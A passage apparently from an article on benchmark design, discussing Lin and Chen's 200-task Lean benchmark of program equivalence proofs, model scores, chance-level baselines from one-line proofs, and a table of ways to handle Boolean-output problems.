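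In one of the simpler tasks, let $q$ be the quotient and $r$ the remainder when $n$ is divided by 3. The first program computes $q^2 - q + n$ and the second computes $q(q+2) + r$. They agree because $n = 3q + r$, so

$$q^2 - q + 3q + r = q^2 + 2q + r = q(q+2) + r$$

The Lean proof also has to deal with details such as subtraction, which stops at zero for natural numbers but not for integers.

All 200 pairs are equivalent, so if the benchmark asked for a yes/no verdict, a model could score 100% by always answering Yes. With proofs, the best score was 1.5%:

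| Model | Tasks proved out of 200 |
| --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M3 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 2 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 0 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote half of the code in the benchmark but proved nothing about it. Lin and Chen conclude that writing correct code and reasoning about it are different abilities.

It is harder to settle whether the benchmark measures reasoning about code or skill at writing Lean. Lin and Chen's best evidence that it measures reasoning about code is that 21 of the tasks have a one-line proof made of standard proof-search commands, yet 13 of those 21 were not proved by any model. They argue that if the proof is that short, the difficulty probably lies in understanding the programs.

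But a model can work out why two programs agree and still fail to find the Lean command that proves it. Each model had one attempt and got no error messages, so a single syntax mistake meant failure. The three specialist provers are good at Lean, but they are small models from 2025. Judging from the figures, the eight proofs were spread across eight different tasks, all among the 21 easy ones, so a second attempt might well have produced others.

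The one-line proofs also show that requiring a proof doesn't reduce the chance level to zero. One line proves 17 of the tasks, so a model that submitted it every time, without reading either program, would score 8.5% and beat all six models. Lin and Chen chose that line with hindsight, after trying 481 templates, and it relies on a command from 2025. But a line that uses only commands from 2024 or earlier still proves nine tasks, three times as many as the best model. Lin and Chen point out that choosing the right line for a task takes some reasoning about the programs, unlike submitting the same line every time.

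Lin and Chen tested no closed models, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and did not give the models they tested access to Lean. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about what the strongest models can prove, especially when they can use a proof checker.

### When to exclude, adjust or redesign

| Method | Uniform guesser's score on a Boolean function | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
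| Adjust for chance | 50%, rescaled to 0 | Larger errors, and an assumption about how models guess |
| Exclude | None, since the problem is gone | Boolean functions go untested |
| Pick the True input out of five | 20% | The model may never check the False inputs |
| Score five inputs jointly | About 3% | Five times as many questions, and slips count heavily |
| Ask for intermediate values | Close to 0 | A harder question than the original |
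| Ask for a proof | Close to 0 | Also tests proof writing, and suits only general claims |

Existing scores can only be adjusted, and only if the results are available by output type. Excluding Boolean problems makes sense in training, where adjustment has no effect, and for error measures such as the reversion rate that become meaningless on Booleans. Exclusion is harder to justify for a new benchmark meant to represent ordinary code. There, asking for an intermediate value is usually the easiest fix, but joint scoring is better when the Boolean itself matters, as with a function that checks whether an input is valid.
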